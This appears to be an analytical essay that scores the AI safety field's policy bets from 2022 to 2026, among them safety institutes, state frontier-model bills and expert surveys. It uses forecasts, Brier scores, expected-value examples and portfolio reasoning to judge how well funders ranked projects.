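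The contrast between the two countries fits Leicht's 2024 advice quite well. The British institute is better funded and has close ties to the rest of government. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But British ministers supported the institute throughout, so its money and connections may have resulted from that support, and they might not have protected it from a hostile government.

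It is harder to say whether earlier advocacy gave the Trump administration the idea of testing models before release. Biden's order and the American institute's own tests were obvious precedents. But Hassett's comparison was with medicines, which officials could have thought of without help from the AI safety field. Earlier work probably mattered more for the details, because officials with eight weeks to write a policy tend to use methods somebody has already tried.

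The AI safety field may have helped to produce the warning that governments got from Mythos, because it had put money and talent into testing and into Anthropic. Anthropic recognised the model's hacking ability and held the model back from the public. A company that tested less might have released it and left governments to learn about that ability from attackers. Anthropic also had commercial and legal reasons to be careful, so nobody can say how much the field contributed.

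### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the election may have destroyed the federal bets, and Mythos may have revived some of their ideas. Past evidence isn't enough to separate the explanations fully, because the election, faster AI progress and the field's own choices all came within a few years of each other. The next two years should provide better evidence, since Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president.

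| Explanation | What should happen by the end of 2028 if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates moved too early | Rules that specialists negotiate quietly pass and last, while bills with loud campaigns behind them fail or provoke a backlash | A loud campaign wins a strong law that lasts |
| The election undid the bets | Congress passes stronger safety bills, and Trump vetoes them | Congress passes nothing, or Trump signs a strong law |
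| The bets aimed too low | Lawmakers who hear directly about extinction support limits on AI more often than similar colleagues | They sign statements but vote like everyone else |
| Events move policy | New rules soon follow incidents and cover the dangers those incidents revealed | A strong law passes on a danger that has not yet caused an incident |

Campaigners such as ControlAI could test the direct approach by choosing at random which lawmakers to brief first, then comparing what the two groups say and how they vote over the following year. This would be better evidence than a count of signatures, although with 75 lawmakers in each group the experiment would detect only large effects. If 10% of unbriefed lawmakers spoke publicly about superintelligence, about 28% of briefed lawmakers would have to do so for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

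Government files may already contain the best evidence on Mythos. Drafts and emails from April and May 2026 could show whether the people who wrote the executive order used Biden's order, the British tests or advice from the American institute. Researchers could also compare countries, because every government learned of Mythos in the same week. If governments with well-funded institutes responded faster or more precisely than similar governments without them, that would be good evidence that the early investment helped.

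## Testing the ranking methods against the record

Whichever explanation is right, funders and advocates will have to keep ranking projects, so it matters how well they ranked them between 2022 and 2025. The table shows where the five bets stood on 5 December 2026.

| Bet | Adopted? | Carried out? | Lasted? | Reduced risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises to governments | Yes | Partly, and best where the promise was specific | Partly, since companies weakened the strongest promise | Little sign of it |
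| Company scaling policies | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since the policies remain without the firmest pledges to pause | Probably a little, through safeguards against biological misuse |
| Rules triggered by training compute | Yes | Partly | Yes in the EU and California, no at the US federal level | Unknown |
| Government safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes in Britain, in altered form in the US | Probably a little, through flaws that companies then fixed |
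| State frontier-model bills | SB 1047 no, three later laws yes | Partly | So far | Unproven |

All five bets pass the adoption test if the state laws that followed SB 1047 count as part of the same bet. Only the scaling policies and the institutes have specific evidence of reduced risk, and most of that evidence comes from people with a stake in the result.

Five results can't show whether a ranking was good, because a good ranking also has to put weaker projects lower. The published lists are longer, so they allow a better test.

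### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

An idea on the list that Muehlhauser published in April 2023 counts as "adopted" if a binding American rule in force on 5 December 2026 covers its core. It counts as "partly" adopted if a binding rule covers some of it, or if the government does some of it without a rule. State laws count because most leading developers are in California.

| | Idea | Adopted? | Reason |
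|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software export controls | No | Biden's controls never took effect, and the government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted under three weeks |
| 2 | Security features on chips | No | Bills are pending in Congress |
| 3 | Chip tracking and cluster licences | No | The duty to report large clusters ended in January 2025 |
| 4 | Licences for frontier models | No | The White House considered licensing in 2026 and dropped it |
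| 5 | Information security rules | Partly | California makes large developers follow security practices that they write themselves |
| 6 | Testing rules | Partly | Federal testing is voluntary, but Illinois has enacted independent audits |
| 7 | Safety research funding | Partly | The American institute gets about $10 million a year for all its work |
| 8 | Security research funding | Partly | The government funds research on cyber defence, as it did before 2023 |
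| 9 | Antitrust safe harbour | No | Companies still have no such protection |
| 10 | Incident reporting | Partly | California requires it but leaves out most near misses |
| 11 | Clearer liability | No | The duty of reasonable care fell with SB 1047 |
| 12 | Rapid shutdown | No | Newsom has only ordered research into it |

Of the twelve ideas, five are partly in place and seven are not in place at all. Some of the seven came closer than the table suggests. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the administration's brief interest in licensing the most powerful models, which ended with the voluntary order of June 2026. Idea 2 could still advance within weeks. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress have circulated language from the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill, and that House leaders of both parties want some chip restrictions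 in it.

Incident reporting has spread furthest, with laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

This poor rate of adoption doesn't show that Muehlhauser chose badly, because he was judging what each policy would do if a government adopted it. Those judgments can be checked only for policies that governments adopted, and most of his were never tried. Ideas 7 and 8 are hard to score because he named no amount of money, so almost any spending counts as partial success.

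Most of the five ideas that partly succeeded involved companies disclosing or testing something, or the government spending a modest sum. Four of the failed ideas (1, 3, 4 and 12) would have let officials withhold permission or switch something off. Muehlhauser did not give odds for each idea, so readers can't check whether he expected this pattern.

### The survey's top practices

Schuett and colleagues asked in spring 2023 what AI companies should do, so the marks below are for the companies they named, which were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The table covers the five practices with the highest average ratings, and 98% of respondents supported each one. The marks are based on published policies and on reports by outsiders, who can't see most of what the companies do.

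| Practice | Adopted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Yes | All five companies have published frameworks for severe risks |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | Yes | The frameworks depend on such tests, though their thoroughness varies |
| Commission outside audits before deployment | Partly | Government testing is voluntary, and the auditors promised under the White House accord are not due until the end of December |
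| Restrict unsafe uses of a model | Yes | British testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried |
| Attack models to find their flaws (red-teaming) | Yes | It is routine before major releases |

Comparing the survey's four out of five with Muehlhauser's none out of twelve is not a fair test of surveys against individual judgement, because Schuett and colleagues took many of their statements from what companies were already doing or had announced. Red-teaming was common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and companies already assessed risks before releasing models. OpenAI had also said it planned to commission outside audits, the only one of the survey's top practices that was still just a plan in 2023 and the only one that remains incomplete. Muehlhauser, by contrast, proposed laws that did not exist.

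A better test is whether practices that experts rated higher did better than those they rated lower. The evidence is mixed at best. Pausing when a model is dangerous enough ranked 16th of 50, yet by July 2026 four leading companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Several companies now hand over models before release, although telling a government before deployment ranked only 46th. Respondents somewhat agreed that companies should have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. None of the companies appeared to have any of these in 2023, so they would be a good test of influence, but there is no public count of how many companies have them now.

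The survey was not meant to predict adoption, so these mismatches are not errors, but they do show that the ratings are hard to interpret. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they wondered whether the low rating for telling rival companies about a release meant that experts thought it undesirable or merely unrealistic. The difference matters to a funder because more campaigning may help an unrealistic idea, while an undesirable one deserves no money.

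### Combining desirability with the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how much the odds of success can change a ranking. Suppose a funder can back either a safety bill or a new testing institute. If everything goes well, the bill does 5 units of good and the institute does 3.

| | Chance of adoption | Chance of being carried out | Chance of lasting | Benefit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
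| Bill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Institute | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.84 |

Experts who rate only desirability will rank the bill first. When the funder multiplies each rating by the chance of success, the institute ranks above the bill, even though it has only a 50% chance of lasting.

But a failed bill can lead to a later one. Suppose that if the first bill fails, there is a 0.5 chance of a successor worth 2. This adds:

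0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8

The first bill is now worth 0.56 + 0.8 = 1.36, so the order reverses. Something similar happened in California, where Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

The new answer is easily reversed. If a law as good as the successor had a 0.3 chance of passing without any first bill, the expected value without that bill would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The first bill would then add only 1.36 − 0.6 = 0.76, which puts the institute ahead again. A defeat can also strengthen the bill's opponents, and if the expected harm from a defeat is above 0.65 units, that alone would put the institute ahead.

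People also disagree about the bill's benefit. KQED quotes Gary Marcus, a scientist critical of generative AI, who thought amendments had left SB 1047 with mainly symbolic value. If the bill's benefit were 1 instead of 5, it would be worth 0.11 through passing and 0.8 through failing. A funder should be suspicious of this result, because most of the bill's estimated value would then come from what happens after it fails.

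### Why five bets count as fewer

Results that share a cause contain less information than their number suggests. If every pair of cases has the same correlation, the number of independent cases they are worth is:

number of cases / (1 + (number of cases − 1) × correlation)

A correlation of 0 means that one result tells you nothing about another, and a correlation of 1 means that the cases always succeed or fail together. With an invented correlation of 0.6, the five bets count as:

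5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5

There is too little evidence to tell a good ranking method from a bad one. More cases of the same kind would hardly help, since twenty bets with this correlation would provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent bets. Researchers would learn more from a few projects in other countries or under other governments.

The real correlation may well be below 0.6, because Britain's institute and the EU's rules did not depend on an American election. But federal politics affected the states more than one might expect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that closely resembled California's SB 53, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed"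 to the bill, which then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

Colorado may be another example. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. California and New York kept their laws under the same president, so state bills do not all succeed or fail together.

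### Hindsight, chosen cases and chosen dates

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known historical conflict. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than did those who were not told. Besides distorting the odds people think they would have given, knowing the outcome can distort how they judge a decision even when they know the odds, which is called outcome bias.

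Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was less obvious in September 2024 than it looks now, when it is easy to attribute to industry pressure. In an online discussion called *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant noted that Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills, and had seen no evidence for a higher figure except a betting site. Another replied that the governor was much more exposed than ordinary legislators and wanted to be president. Both arguments were reasonable at the time, so anyone who says the bill's backers should have expected the veto needs to explain what was wrong with relying on the 15% rate.

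The choice of cases can mislead just as badly. About 12% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 were enacted (131 of 1,134), according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier models, so 12% is only a rough starting point, but it is a useful check on the impression, drawn from the famous successes in California, New York and Illinois, that state legislation is an excellent bet.

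The five bets are also all well known, so they leave out projects that failed too early for anyone to notice. Muehlhauser published his list before the results came in, which is an advantage here because nobody can add a success or quietly remove a failure.

When a bet is scored also matters. In February 2025, the new administration planned to lay off government staff who were still on probation, including most of the staff at the American safety institute. Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts "may prove fatal" to the institute. Someone who scored it that month would probably have called it a lost bet. By December 2026 it had testing agreements with five companies, although it had largely stopped publishing results.

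Muehlhauser's score also depends on the scoring date. On 19 January 2025, ideas 3 and 4 would have counted as partly adopted, because Biden's order required reports on large clusters and training runs. Idea 1 would arguably have counted too, because the administration had just issued new export controls. Idea 10, incident reporting, would have failed. By December 2026, ideas 1, 3 and 4 no longer counted, but idea 10 did. A critic and a defender could each pick a date that suited them, so funders should choose a project's scoring dates when they approve it.

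### Forecasts made at the time

Written forecasts are the best protection against hindsight, and researchers can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

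Forecasts of some of the bets are still available on Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts. Before the deadline for SB 1047, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* had a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and the bill becoming law without a signature at 6%, which gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law. Someone who relied only on Newsom's 15% veto rate would have given it an 85% chance, and received a Brier score of 0.72 when he vetoed it.

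The last forecast on Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) was an 88.5% chance that someone would revoke or materially amend Biden's order before November 2028. An undated copy of Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* shows a 48% chance that the government would announce the closure of the American institute in 2025. An early copy of Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* shows 51%, and the question resolved Yes after Newsom signed SB 53.

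| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 23% | No | 0.05 |
| A president revokes or amends Biden's order | 88.5% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Government announces the institute's closure in 2025 | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |

The average is 0.13, a good deal better than guessing 50% each time. But the sample is very small, and the exact dates of the forecasts are unknown. A forecast made the week before a decision is much easier than one made when a funder had to choose. The forecast about Biden's order may date from after the election, when repeal was close to certain.

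Scoring some very accurate closing forecasts would be misleading. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) ended at 1%, for a nearly perfect score of 0.0001, but it closed the day after the veto, so forecasters could have read the outcome in the news. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd also ended at 1% on whether the United States would enact substantive AI regulation by the end of 2025. That was correct, but the last forecast is weak evidence of what the crowd thought a year earlier.

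The answer to the question about the institute depended heavily on wording. The government renamed and reorganised the institute in June 2025 without announcing a closure. A moderator decided that it was still the same organisation and resolved the Manifold question as No, while one user argued that the new body was no longer about safety. The dispute makes little difference to the 48% forecast, which scores 0.23 if the answer is No and 0.27 if it is Yes, but it would greatly change the score of a confident forecast.

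Funders could also have estimated the risk to Biden's order without a forecasting site. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order* collects public predictions, starting with the Republican Party's July 2024 promise to repeal the order. Assuming a 50% chance that Trump would win and a 95% chance that he would keep the promise, the order had about a 48% chance of ending soon after the inauguration. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the repeal as Trump keeping a campaign promise.

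Other forecasts are less useful. Metaculus' *Will the FLOPs thresholds outlined in the US Executive Order* gives a 75% chance of a change both by 2025 and by 2030, which implies that a change between those years was impossible. Only nine people traded on Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024), which stood at 34%. Since the institute's budget was still about $10 million in November 2026, the answer was probably no.

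All these questions are about whether a measure would pass or survive, because nobody could settle afterwards whether it had reduced risk.

### What each method could have caught

Surveys are good at finding measures that people with different views all support. Funders could also have learned from them which measures had weak political prospects, if the organisers had asked respondents to estimate the odds that each measure would be adopted. This would have taken respondents a few more minutes.

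A panel of European experts answered both kinds of question in mid-2024. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a Delphi study that looks for disagreements and the reasons behind them instead of consensus. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 responded, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with some answering both. They rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for probability and for desirability, and could explain their answers.

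The panel's ratings of desirability and likelihood were far apart. Most of the panel (86%) considered strong global institutions or treaties on AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% considered them likely. Nearly half wanted safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, but 82% thought this unlikely or were neutral about its likelihood. Schuett and colleagues' ratings could not have revealed such a gap.

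The panel also identified a weakness that later affected SB 53. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as technology changed, 84% rated adequate enforcement resources as important. Only 61% said the same of a definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies, which the EU had emphasised. One respondent doubted self-regulation because companies had promised Britain early access to models and then did not provide it.

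Only two people from industry answered the panel's first round and only one answered the second, which may help explain why 80% opposed continued reliance on self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues also did not give the panel the full first-round results to reconsider, which a conventional Delphi study would have done. A Delphi panel could have warned American funders that enforcement would be weak, but it probably would not have predicted when a particular governor would veto a particular bill.

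One person's judgment can include useful points that are lost in an average. For example, Muehlhauser left new international agreements off his list, and the vague New Delhi declaration supports that decision. He also warned that controls on chip exports would need constant upkeep by officials who understood the technology. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by the following May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None of those chips had shipped by then. In November 2026 the administration had to issue a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

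However, an expert's best predictions are easy to find afterwards. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules were often more accurate than the experts. Forecasters who practised and kept score did considerably better in his later tournaments. This is a reason to ask experts for numerical forecasts, and to be careful with a single expert who has given none.

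Forecasting is the best of these methods at catching political risks, if someone asks a clear question early enough. In March 2025, for example, the charity evaluator GiveWell collected forecasts of American health aid for fiscal years 2025 to 2027 from several sources, including its contacts and Metaculus users. An AI safety funder could have asked in 2023 how likely the American institute was to keep its budget and independence under each possible president.

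Forecasts can also focus attention on whatever is easiest to verify. In July 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what AI safety projects would achieve at different levels of funding. For one advocacy group, success required two qualifying citations from official or similar bodies. FutureSearch lowered its estimates at every funding level partly because such bodies seldom give formal credit to outsiders. The group might influence a law without being cited, or collect citations that change nothing, so even an accurate forecast of its citations is a poor estimate of its effect on safety.

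Spreading money across a portfolio of projects can protect a funder from wrong predictions, although it doesn't predict which projects will succeed. Suppose a funder backs five projects that each have a 50% chance of surviving an election. On average, 2.5 will survive, whether or not their outcomes are linked. But the chance of losing all five is 50% if they depend on the same result and about 3% if they are independent.

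This method requires a funder to list what each project depends on. Without predicting who would win the 2024 presidential election, a funder making this list in late 2023 would have seen that Biden's order and the American institute both relied on the president's authority, while the EU's AI Act and the British institute did not.

Spreading money across projects does not raise the total expected value, and it lowers that total if it means backing weaker projects. A funder who cares only about the total, as hits-based giving recommends, has little reason to do it. The case for spreading money is much stronger when the first success does most of the good. If the main goal is for at least one capable government to be able to test frontier models, a second institute in another country is worth more than its own expected value suggests.
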